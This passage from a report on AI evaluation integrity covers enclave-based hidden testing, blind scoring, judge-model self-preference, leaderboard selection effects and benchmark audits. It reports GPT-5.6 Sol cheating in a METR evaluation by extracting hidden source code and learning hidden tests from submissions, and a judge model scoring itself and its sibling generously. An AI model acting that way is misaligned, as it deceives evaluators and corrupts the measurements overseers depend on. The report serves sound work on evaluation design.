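The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10%. It roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine, but the lack of a GPU added far more time and expense. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure matches their result for ordinary processors without the enclave. With the enclave, their prices give a ratio of about 48. Running 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens each, including the answers, would take about three days and $29 in the enclave, versus 41 minutes and 60 cents on the GPU. The cost is trivial, but the delay would rule out long tests of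 AI agents.

The compressed model also scored lower, mainly because it was less precise and had less room for text. An evaluator using this set-up would test a slightly different model from the one on sale. Schnabl and colleagues' enclave can certify that the compressed version came from the original, but this doesn't prove that the two behave alike.

GPU enclaves have made most of these figures obsolete. Trask and colleagues put the overhead at less than 5%, but they took that number from NVIDIA and didn't measure it in the pilots. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports tests by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters. In the enclave, the model ran 6.7% slower in normal use and 33.4% slower with tools that record its internal activity.

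The difference arises because the enclave has to encrypt everything that passes between the main processor and the GPU. Normally the processor can start a sequence of GPU operations with one instruction, but the recording tools force it to send them one at a time, and each message adds a small delay. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for the company whose enclaves Pour Demain used, so they have an interest in presenting the results favorably. Still, even a one-third slowdown is minor compared with the benefit of letting an evaluator look inside a model without taking the weights away.

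The size of the model may be a bigger obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, so it is smaller than Google DeepMind's description of it as "frontier class" suggests. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such GPUs for its weights alone. Pour Demain managed with eight larger GPUs, but Trask and colleagues expect the biggest models to need many connected machines, a setup they have not yet demonstrated. More connections between machines also give an attacker more chances to learn something from traffic patterns.

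For now, the main burden is people's time. Trask and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck but don't say how many hours they took. The 28 minutes in 2024 is a lower bound, because everyone was on the same call and there was nothing confidential to argue about. A public body testing a dozen models a year would need standard contracts and pre-approved, reusable code.

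Secrecy can also make the evaluation worse. After one early evaluation by the group that became METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models. But they would rather give evaluators more information about the model than show developers the test, even if evaluators then waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knew. An evaluator could also show the developer a few example prompts to get advice on the set-up, and keep the other prompts hidden.

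### Does "double-blind" fit?

"Double-blind", in Google DeepMind's sense of the term, fairly describes the design, and the pilots protected the prompts much better than a promise of zero data retention would have. But the claim of "cryptographic guarantees" is too strong for what happened in practice, because AVERI relied on Google's honesty about the uninspected code and the attestation.

The pilots also did not use blind scoring. AVERI's staff knew they were scoring Gemini, and hiding the prompts from Google did nothing to prevent the staff from judging Gemini's answers too kindly or too harshly. Trask and colleagues also use the phrase "mutual secrecy", which describes the pilots more accurately and doesn't imply that the scoring was blind.

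## Scoring without knowing whose output it is

Scorers who know whose output they are judging, as AVERI's staff did in the enclave pilot, can unknowingly let hopes of future work or dislike of the company influence close calls. Blind scoring withholds that information and is far cheaper than an enclave, but the evaluator has to arrange much of it before anyone reads an output.

### The procedure in order

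Suppose an evaluator has answers from four models to the same 50 prompts, 200 answers in all, and wants people to score them.

1. Freeze the rubric before anyone who can change it sees an output. The evaluator can try it out on answers from models outside the test, then publish a commitment to the final text. Someone who had already read the 200 answers could add a rule that happens to suit one model, such as excusing any harmful answer that comes with a warning.
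2. Strip names and metadata. A model's name can appear in its answer or in a file name, and the response time or price can identify it too. The evaluator keeps the originals so that a reviewer can check what the redaction removed.
3. Give each answer its own random label. Labels like A1 to A50 and B1 to B50 would hide the names but show which answers share an author, so one slip would unmask all 50.
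4. Shuffle the order separately for each scorer. Scorers get tired and their standards drift, which would be unfair to a model whose answers always came last.
5. Give the key, which links labels to models, to someone who doesn't score. Publish a commitment to it so that nobody can swap entries later.
6. Have at least two people score every answer without discussing it.
7. Measure how well they agree, and settle disagreements while the key is still sealed.
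8. Lock the scores with another commitment, then open the key.

Khan (2026), in *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models*, followed several of these steps when five models ranked one another's answers to 25 prompts. Khan removed identifying marks where possible, used labels such as "Answer 1", shuffled the order for each judge and withheld the key matching labels to models until the ranking was over. But each model also ranked its own answers, so a fifth of its score came from its own ranking. Khan also required plain-text answers, which hides formatting habits but changes what the models write. Removing the formatting afterwards would avoid that change.

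Agreement needs a measure that allows for luck. If two scorers each fail 16 of the 200 answers but pick them at random, they will still agree on about 85% of the answers, because most answers pass. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two scorers each fail 16 answers and have 12 of them in common, they agree on 96% of the answers and kappa is about 0.73. A low kappa often means the rubric is vague. Two scorers who favour the same company will agree with each other, so a high kappa doesn't rule out bias.

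### Which jobs one person can combine

Blind scoring doesn't need a large team, but some jobs give a person knowledge that disqualifies them from others.

| Two jobs | Can one person do both? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rubric and scoring | Yes, if the rubric is frozen before the outputs exist | The author can't have fitted it to a model |
| Running the models and scoring | No | The person has seen which model wrote what |
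| Redacting the outputs and scoring | No | The person has read the names |
| Running the models, redacting and holding the key | Yes | All three jobs require knowing the source |
| Holding the key and settling disagreements | No | The person could settle them in one model's favour |
| Holding the key and analysing the scores | Better not | An analyst can do most of the work with coded model names |

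Three people are enough for a small evaluation. One runs the models, redacts the outputs and holds the key, and the other two score. The developer's staff shouldn't hold the key or score. They can comment on a draft rubric, as long as the evaluator decides what goes into it.

### What knowing the source did in clinical trials

The best evidence that knowing the source changes scores comes from medicine. Some clinical trials have two assessors judge the same patients, one who knows which treatment each patient received and one who doesn't. If their judgments differ in the same direction across many trials, knowing the treatment is the likely cause.

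*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) reviewed such trials with subjective yes-or-no judgements. Assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average. The true figure could plausibly be from 4% to 57%, according to the confidence interval in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016).

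*Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (2013), by the same group, found a similar bias when assessors rated patients on subjective scales. Knowing which treatment patients had received shifted the estimated effect by 0.23 standard deviations in the treatment's favour. In a third review, of the time patients took to reach some event, this knowledge exaggerated the hazard ratio (the relative rate at which the event happens) by 27%. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* reports that the exaggeration ranges from 27% to 68% across types of outcome.

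Very few misjudged patients were enough to produce the 36%. The assessors who knew the treatment misclassified a median of 3% of patients per trial, so they almost always agreed with their blinded colleagues. The same could happen when scoring an AI model. If 16 of its 200 answers should fail and a scorer who favors the model passes six of them, the failure rate drops from 8% to 5%, even though the scorer judged 97% of the answers correctly. An evaluator who reported only the 97% would make the scoring look much more reliable than it was.

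Comparisons between different trials give weaker evidence of bias. Page and colleagues found almost no average difference between trials that blinded their assessors and trials that didn't. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found no average difference across 858 trials, even for subjective harms. But trials that blind their assessors may differ from the rest in other ways, which can hide a bias or create one. *The impact of blinding on trial results* rates the certainty of the evidence as moderate within trials and low between trials.

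The 36% doesn't transfer directly to AI, since a doctor who hopes a treatment works is in a different position from a contractor scoring chatbot answers. But the evidence does suggest that blinding matters most when scoring requires judgment, such as deciding whether an answer is "harmful", because the scorer's opinion of the developer can influence the score. It matters less when a program checks multiple-choice answers against a key. Preventing this bias is also better than trying to correct it later, because according to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, no analysis can reliably remove it once it has entered the data.

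### Seven AI judges, with and without names

Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, made a similar comparison with AI models as the scorers. They collected three models' answers to 58 questions, half factual and half subjective, and stored them so that the wording couldn't change. Seven judge models scored each answer twice, once without a name and once with the name of the model that wrote it. No model judged its own answers.

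Names made little difference on most factual questions. The biggest gaps came from questions about the international contest over computer chips, where the Chinese models GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 32B gave the Indian model Sarvam M 7.00 and 5.20 more points when shown its name (p-values 0.025 and 0.043). A p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the name made no difference. Across all the political questions, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B gave OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B an extra 1.56 points, with a p-value of 0.003 but only nine answers. Pardasani and Singh conclude that the bias grows with the political sensitivity of the question.

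Their data are too thin for that. Their two main tables contain 36 tests, one for each pairing of judge and author on each half of the questions. Three have p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about two. A standard correction for 36 tests would require a p-value below about 0.0014, but the lowest is 0.0042. On the subjective questions, the gap was positive in ten pairings and negative in eight, so there was no general tendency to reward a known name.

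Pardasani and Singh also don't state the scale of the scores, so readers can't tell whether seven points is a lot. Their formula subtracts the score with the name from the score without it, so a positive gap would mean that the name lowered the score, which is the opposite of what they write. They describe the work as a pilot and call for larger samples. The design is good, and an evaluator could repeat it with several hundred questions at little cost.

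They also propose a way to prove that a judge scored blind. The judge publishes a hash of its score combined with a secret random number on a blockchain before the other model reveals its name. An ordinary public commitment would work as well. Either method proves only that the judge fixed its score before the official reveal. Somebody could have told the judge the name earlier, or the judge could have recognised the model's style.

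### K-Bench

In *K-Bench* (2026), Brueckner, Patel and colleagues describe a full-scale attempt at blind scoring. They work for K-Dense, a company whose web application runs AI agents on scientific tasks. They drew 200 user sessions at random, gave each user's first request to nine models, and kept the 178 requests that all nine would run, for a total of 1,602 runs. Three judge models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and xAI's Grok 4.5) each scored every run. The resulting 4,806 assessments cost $997, or about 21 cents each.

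Because the judges could open the files each agent had produced, Brueckner and colleagues had a lot to redact. They removed the names of models and vendors from the agents' text and withheld the cost per token, which can identify a vendor. They also replaced the directory names with codes from a *keyed hash*, which nobody can compute without a secret key. With an ordinary hash, anyone who knew how the directories were named could have hashed each possible name and matched the results. The files were read-only, and hashes taken before and after scoring confirmed that no judge had altered them.

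The rubric has eight dimensions, each scored from 0 to 10, and an 8 means a scientist would accept the work with minor edits. It is dated 7 August, the day after the runs began. Nothing suggests that anyone fitted it to the outputs, but publishing a commitment to it before the first run would have ruled that out.

The judges ranked the nine models in almost the same order, with an agreement of 0.955 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. But their average scores ranged from 5.37 to 6.38, and they differed most on scientific accuracy, where pairs of judges were 1.47 points apart on average. OpenAI's judge gave no model an average as high as 8, while the other two each gave two models an average above 8. Blinding can't resolve this kind of disagreement, because a judge can be stricter than the others without favouring any model.

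Two of the judges were also among the models being scored, so Brueckner and colleagues could look for favouritism that survived the redaction. For each of these two, they took the gap between its score for itself and its average score for the other models, then subtracted the same gap in the other two judges' scores. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself 7.90 and the rest 5.06, a gap of 2.84. The other two judges gave it 8.10 and the rest 6.09, a gap of 2.01. The excess was 0.83 points for GPT-5.6 Sol but only 0.11 for Grok 4.5.

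An excess of 0.83 was enough to put the winner in doubt.

| Model scored | GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | Qwen3.8 Max as judge | Grok 4.5 as judge | Average of all three | Average without GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | 8.20 | 8.01 | 8.04 | 8.11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.40 | 8.29 | 8.15 | 7.61 | 8.22 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the three judges, came first only because of its own vote. It also ranked its sibling, GPT-5.6 Luna, second, while both other judges ranked Luna fourth. Brueckner and colleagues can't tell whether Sol recognised its family's style or has different standards that its family happens to meet. They also didn't run the test with the names left in, so they can't say how much favouritism the redaction prevented.

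### Testing whether the blinding worked

Reports often say that scoring was blind without explaining how. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* looked at 52 trials, 18 of which relied on assessors' ratings. All 18 reported blinding their assessors, but five didn't explain how. An AI evaluation should state what it redacted and who held the key. It should also test whether the blinding worked, which takes one extra question.

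After the scorers have locked their scores and before anyone opens the key, the evaluator asks them to guess which model wrote each answer. Asking earlier would encourage them to look for clues. With 200 answers, 50 from each of four models, someone guessing at random would be right about 50 times. If the scorers are right 90 times, the blinding has failed, because the chance of doing that well by luck is less than one in a billion.

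The same numbers give a rough idea of how badly it failed. If the scorers recognise a share *k* of the answers and guess at random on the rest, their share of correct guesses *a* with *m* models will be

*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*

With *a* = 0.45 and *m* = 4, *k* is about 0.27. The scorers would have recognised about 53 of the 200 answers.

A score closer to 50 is harder to interpret. Random guessing produces 61 or more correct answers less than once in 20 attempts, so 61 is a reasonable threshold for concern. But scorers who recognise one answer in ten would fall below that threshold about a quarter of the time, so 55 correct guesses is weak evidence that the blinding held. The test also needs equal numbers of answers from each model, because if half came from one model, a scorer could get 100 right by naming that model every time.

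Scorers can guess correctly without a leak, for example by assuming that the best answers come from the most famous model. To check for this, the evaluator can ask scorers what they based each guess on, or see whether they still guess well among answers that received the same score. Wrong guesses can also bias the scores, because a scorer who consistently mistakes one model for another can favour the wrong company while guessing no better than chance.

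A failed test shows only that the scorers could have been biased. To estimate the bias itself, the evaluator can have a second group score a random sample of the answers with the names shown, as Pardasani and Singh did with their judges. If showing the names barely changes the scores, a leak matters less.

Judge models can take the same guessing test, preferably in a separate session. K-Bench did not include such a test. Its self-preference measure would not detect a judge that recognised every rival's output but treated them all fairly. It also would not detect Qwen3.8 Max favouring another vendor, because that judge had no runs of its own.

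### When there is little to hide

Many commissioned evaluations test only one model, so random labels can't hide whose answers are being scored. Evaluators can fix this by adding decoys, which are other models' answers to the same prompts. If an evaluator mixes 200 answers from the tested model with 100 from each of two rivals, a scorer who knows which developer commissioned the work still can't be sure which model produced any particular answer. Older versions of the tested model work poorly as the only decoys, because a scorer who favours the developer would favour them too.

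Decoys double the number of answers each scorer has to score in this example. At five minutes an answer, that adds about 17 hours per scorer. If the prompts are secret, the decoys should come from models the evaluator can run on its own machines.

Some decoys can also test whether a scorer is too lenient. Suppose 20 of them are answers that a separate group of experts has already agreed are failures. A scorer who excuses three in four failures will mark only about five of the 20 as failures. Blinding alone would not reveal this leniency, because the scorer is equally lenient toward every model.

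Live conversations are harder to disguise than stored answers. VentureBeat reported that Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, has users talk to two models at once without naming the vendors. In any such test, a user can ask the model who made it, so the operator has to catch any reply that reveals the vendor.

Agents' logs are even harder to anonymize, because they record what an agent did as well as what it wrote. K-Bench's judges saw a list of every action an agent took, with a notice if the run had been cut off. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra accounted for 115 of the 258 cut-off runs. A judge who knew this and guessed Nemotron whenever the notice appeared would be right 45% of the time, compared with 11% for a random guess among nine models. Agents also differed in how often they checked their own work. Claude Opus 5 did so about 24 times per run, while Google's Gemma 4 31B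 did so less than once on average.

The evaluator can't discard the log, since it may be the only evidence that an agent did the work it claims. But the evaluator can split the scoring between two people. One reads the log and answers narrow factual questions, such as whether the agent ran the analysis it reports. The other sees those findings, but not the log, and judges the quality of the final answer and files.

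A judge model made by the developer under test may favour models from its own family, as GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to do. Using it through the developer's interface also gives the developer prompts that the evaluator may have tried to hide. K-Bench relied on zero data retention to address this risk.

A panel of judges from different vendors reduces the favouritism but doesn't remove it. In K-Bench, even one vote in three was enough to change the winner. Excusing a judge only from scoring its own maker's outputs can make things worse. GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest judge, so dropping only its vote on itself would have raised its average to 8.11 and left Claude Opus 5 at 7.61. The evaluator should remove the judge from the whole comparison, which is why Brueckner and colleagues suggest excluding contestants from the panel or adding enough neutral judges to outvote them.

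Even the judges on a neutral panel can all make the same mistake, so people should check a random subset of the panel's scores. They should score the answers without seeing the models' names or the panel's verdicts. The evaluator should draw a separate subset for each model, because errors do the most harm when they affect some models more than others. As with the log of conversations, 149 checks per model would probably turn up at least one error if 2% of the scores were wrong. No human scored any of the K-Bench runs, so nobody knows whether a scientist would agree with the judge that found no model acceptable on average or with the two judges that found two models acceptable.

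## Changes made once the scores are known

Blind scoring ends when someone opens the key. From then on, anyone who can still change the result also knows which changes would improve it. A developer can choose which of several tested versions of its model to report, appeal against the failures, or ask for a rerun because a server crashed. The evaluator may want to drop cases it has found to be faulty. There is often a good reason for such changes, but they can turn a fairly drawn sample into one selected with knowledge of the scores.

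### The best of 27

The best-documented example comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Its operator, LMArena (now Arena), turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model *i* a strength π*ᵢ* and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*)

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some developers entered unreleased versions under code names, saw the scores, and published only the scores they liked. To count these versions, they collected about 5,800 contests from early 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. Meta had 27 versions in the ranking shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google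 had ten. A separate ranking for models that read images had another 16 from Meta. These counts are approximate because models sometimes name the wrong maker.

Testing 27 versions raises the best score even if all 27 are equally good. Each measured score is the true level plus some luck. If σ is the standard error (the typical size of that luck), the highest of *n* scores will on average exceed the true level by

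σ · *n* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) d*x*

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(*x*) is the share of the curve below *x*. For *n* = 27 this comes to 2.0σ. A developer that publishes only its best score can therefore expect to overstate its model by two standard errors.

How many points that is depends on the number of votes. Against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000.

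| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess of the best score | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 standard errors | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.5 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.2 | 25 points | 14 points |

A 22-point lead means winning only 53% of votes instead of 50%, but the models' scores are close enough that it can change a model's rank. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

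The first gap can be put down to luck. Given the margins of error, two identical copies would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. The second gap would arise by luck only about 3% of the time, so those two versions probably did differ in quality. A developer that picks the best of many versions benefits from both luck and real quality. If the true quality of 27 versions varied as much as luck did (11 points), the best score would be about 31 points above the average, and only half of that lead would be real.

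Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain from testing several versions, but their figures conflict. The main text reports that testing 20 versions raises the best score by about 50 points, while a summary box reports a rise of about 100 points for ten versions. In the same simulation, testing ten versions can't raise the best score more than testing 20 does. Neither figure is a good guide to the real ranking.

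Private testing also yields data, because each contest sends a user's prompt to the developers of both models. When Cohere, which employs several of the paper's contributors, went from one version in the ranking to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. They also trained a small model on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data and had another AI model compare its answers with Llama 3.1 8B's on 500 Arena prompts. The small model won on 23.5% of the prompts when trained with no Arena data and on 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. Its score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell slightly.

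The operators also chose which models to keep. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although the official list of retired models named only 47. The mix of prompts changes over time, so a dropped model's score reflects an older and perhaps easier mix.

Cohere competes in the ranking, and the study began after its staff noticed that one of its models appeared less often than rival models. This gave Cohere a motive to look for unfairness, but anyone can check most of the study's arithmetic.

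### The operators' reply and the new rules

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates the effect of private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. It also denies that LMArena favoured anyone, saying that the policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many versions as the system had room for, and that Cohere itself had tested nine in 2025.

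LMArena seems to be right about how much luck affects the score, since 11 points is close to the 14 in the table. It is also right that the effect fades. If a model starts with 1,000 votes that put it 22 points too high and then collects 2,000 fresh ones, its combined score will be only about seven points too high. But readers still can't learn from fresh votes how many versions the developer tried, and the developer keeps the prompts it collected. Most commissioned evaluations also have no fresh votes coming in. The evaluator scores 200 cases once, so any luck stays in the published figure.

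In its reply, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. By September 2025, LMArena had extended the provisional label to every model that a developer tests anonymously and then releases, but its policy required only "enough" fresh votes.

Singh and colleagues had asked the operators to go further by publishing every score permanently and capping the number of private versions, for example at three at a time. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows several versions and states no cap. Arena sends the results for unreleased versions to the developer privately, and the developer can withdraw a version during the test. But once a test of a model already on the market has begun, nobody can stop it, and Arena will publish the score.

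In Meta's case, it was also unclear which version of the model the score belonged to. Willison (2025) quotes the operators' complaint that Meta should have made it clearer that its listed version of Llama 4 was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". A reader who downloaded the ordinary version would have got a different model from the one in the ranking. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, a developer that wants a score published at an early release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ. This check relies on the developer's word, so it is weaker than comparing hashes of the two models.

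### How scores alone give away a hidden test

NIST limits submissions to its face recognition test because developers can tune a system to hidden cases using only the scores. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) show how this could happen on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions where teams submit predicted answers and receive a score. Their attack, applied to 200 yes-or-no questions, has three steps.

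1. Submit 100 sets of answers chosen by coin flips. Each will get about half the questions right, give or take a few percentage points.
2. Keep the sets that scored at least 50%. On average, these are right on about 53% of the questions.
3. For each question, take the majority answer among the sets kept, and submit the result.

The final submission will get about 65% right. With 400 random sets it will get nearly 80%. The attacker hasn't read any of the questions, though, and would get only half of any new ones right. The inflation grows roughly with √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of hidden questions.

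A developer usually can't submit answers chosen by coin flip to an evaluator. But even an honest developer may unintentionally keep changes that help only on those 200 cases whenever it builds on the version of its model that scored better.

The simplest defence is to limit submissions. But inflation grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so an evaluator has to cut them to a quarter to halve it. The limit also has to apply to the developer as a whole, because a developer with twenty-seven code names could make twenty-seven submissions under a limit of one per name. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that if one participant holds several accounts, the number of hidden cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

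The evaluator can also report coarser scores. If a model fails 8% of 200 cases, the standard error is about two percentage points, so an honest developer learns almost nothing from a decimal place. But Blum and Hardt prove that rounding alone isn't enough. With 4,000 hidden answers, their attack still works when the scores are rounded to the nearest 1.6 points.

Blum and Hardt's own method, the Ladder, reports a new score only if a submission beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the participant learns very little from most small variations. In the worst case, the error of Kaggle's method grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the Ladder's grows only with a power of the logarithm of that number. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 4,000 answers and found that Kaggle's scores became badly inflated, while the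 Ladder's became only slightly inflated. However, under the Ladder a developer gets no credit for a small but real improvement, and may not learn that a change has made its model worse.

The strongest defence is a final set of test cases that the evaluator uses only once. Kaggle already holds back part of each test for its final ranking. In the simulation, the attacker's final submission got only about half right on another 8,000 answers that had not been used in the earlier scores. A large gap between the earlier score and the final one is the clearest sign that a developer has tuned its model to the test. Once the evaluator reports the final score, that set is no longer fresh, so the next evaluation needs new cases.

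Repeated testing does not necessarily inflate scores. Blum and Hardt also found little sign of tuning to the test in a real Kaggle competition on photo quality, which had 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams. They suggest that people who use a test only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect already following the Ladder.

### Removing faulty cases

An evaluator who finds a broken test case can hardly ignore it, but removing it changes the selection. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, shows how much this can matter. It has 500 tasks from real software projects, in which the model reads a description of a problem and changes the code. Hidden tests then check whether the change works.

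In early 2026 the best scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising slowly, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause was the models or the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

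They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the hidden tests required details that the task description didn't. One task's tests accepted a solution only if it contained a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description had left out, and the remaining seven had other problems.

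If a model solved 350 of the 500 tasks (70%) and all 82 flawed tasks were among its failures, removing those tasks would raise its score to about 84% (350 of 418). OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark instead of removing the tasks, partly because it had also found that models from several developers had seen some of the tasks in training.

The higher score may well be fairer, since those 82 failures were invalid. But auditing only the failures can reveal only the errors that lowered the score. Passes can be invalid too, because the tests are too weak to catch a bad solution or because the model memorized the answer. If 5% of the 350 passes (about 18) were invalid and counted as failures, the score on the remaining 418 tasks would be 79% instead of 84%.

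OpenAI's own results include suspicious passes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. On one task, the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized when the software project added a feature that the tests required but the task description did not mention.

Auditing one model's failures can also change a ranking. A second model might also have solved 350 tasks, including 31 of the 82 flawed ones. After the flawed tasks were removed, it would have solved 319 of 418, or 76%. The two models, previously tied at 70%, would then be more than seven points apart. Since OpenAI chose which tasks to audit based on o3's failures, a benchmark cleaned up this way would tend to favour o3 and any model with the same weaknesses.

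A fair audit draws passes and failures at random and mixes them so reviewers don't know which is which. The sample needn't be enormous, because if 59 randomly drawn passes are all sound, the share of bad passes is probably below 5%. But checking each task as thoroughly as OpenAI did would take six engineers, which is a good reason to look for flaws before the first run.

Switching to another benchmark doesn't avoid the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI later found flaws in about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. As with FrontierMath's corrected answer key, an evaluator should keep the old version and its scores so that readers can see how the corrections changed the scores.

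### Appeals and reruns

Appeals have the same bias as an audit of failures, which is why four valid corrections turned a correct 8% into 6% in the earlier example. The evaluator can prevent this by reviewing the passes as well. With 200 cases, a second scorer could review all 184 passes in about 15 hours, at five minutes each. In a larger evaluation, the evaluator could review a random sample of the passes and use the errors found to estimate the total. Each appeal should name the case and the part of the rubric that the scorer misapplied. The evaluator can then mix the contested answers with uncontested ones, so that the reviewers don't know which the developer disputes.

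Appeals are difficult when the test set is hidden, because a developer can't contest a case it hasn't seen. The evaluator could give the disputed cases to an outside expert who argues for the developer under a confidentiality agreement. If the developer sees a case, the evaluator should stop treating that case as hidden.

Rerunning only the failed cases lowers the reported failure rate, even if the model is no more reliable. Suppose a model has an 8% chance of failing each prompt on any attempt, and it fails 16 of 200. If the evaluator reruns those 16 and keeps the new results, only about one failure will remain, and the reported rate will drop to about 0.6%. Reruns can look more innocent than other changes because computers do crash, and a crash reveals little about the model. An evaluator who suspects a technical fault should rerun every case the fault could have affected, including the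 passes.

Scores also change when somebody revises the method. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* is a rare public record of such changes. In a July 2026 entry, Arena announced that Claude Fable 5's scores in four rankings now reflected only votes from 1 July onwards, but didn't explain why or give the old scores. Two later entries give much more detail. On 30 September Arena changed its measure of how well AI agents respond to correction, because the old one gave models no credit for getting things right the first time. On 12 October it changed how it measures errors in command-line work, and warned that many models had moved as a result.

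Both revisions seem sensible, and Arena promised to publish recalculated past scores. But when Arena made the first change, it was already clear that the newest frontier models would benefit, since the entry gives their advantage as a reason. Running the old and new measures side by side for a few months would let readers judge how much of a model's rise came from the new definition.

### When the exclusion rule decides the result

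In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had to decide what to do with runs in which the model had cheated. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained.

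| What METR does with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as failure (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The model and the runs are the same in all three rows, but the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Discarding the runs in which the model cheated isn't neutral. It left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and it assumes that the model would otherwise have done about as well on those runs as on the others.

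The other two rules also have problems. Counting cheating as failure understates the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly but found a shortcut first. Counting it as success gives a model credit for work it didn't do, although a reader worried about hacking might want to know that the shortcut worked. The estimates of 11.3 and 71 hours depend on METR catching the cheating, because any cheated run it misses counts as an honest success. METR also thinks how prompts and tasks are worded can affect how often a model cheats.

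METR already had a standard rule, so nobody can reasonably accuse it of choosing 11.3 hours because it liked the number. It also published the other two estimates and said it considered none of them robust. Its conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models rested instead on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI. That was probably the best evidence available, but the final judgement still depended partly on the developer's own figures.

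### Rules, logs and both sets of results

METR's approach is a good model for other evaluators. Before the first run, an evaluator can write down how many versions the developer may submit, which one will count, what makes a case faulty and what justifies a rerun. The evaluator should also specify who decides, preferably someone who can't see the scores, and include a procedure for surprises, such as reporting any unplanned exclusion separately. The evaluator should then publish a commitment to the document.

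The evaluator also needs a numbered log of every run, including those that crashed or that somebody stopped early. Each entry should identify the model version and give the reason for stopping. If the published report mentions one version and the log lists 27, readers should treat the score with caution. The log takes little effort to keep, but a developer may not want to disclose how many versions it tried. The evaluator could agree to publish only the number of versions.

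Finally, the report should give the result with and without the exclusions. Suppose a system fails 16 of 200 cases, and the evaluator then drops six cases as faulty, including five of the failures. The failure rate falls from 8% to 5.7%. The exclusions don't change the verdict if the developer had promised to stay below 10%, but they do if the limit was 7%. In that case, readers should be able to see why the evaluator dropped those six cases.

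A log can't record runs that the evaluator doesn't know about. A developer that has a copy of the cases can test 27 versions on its own computers and submit only the best, and the evaluator will see one normal run. The evaluator can detect this only by using cases that the developer has never been able to test on.

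## Judging a published evaluation

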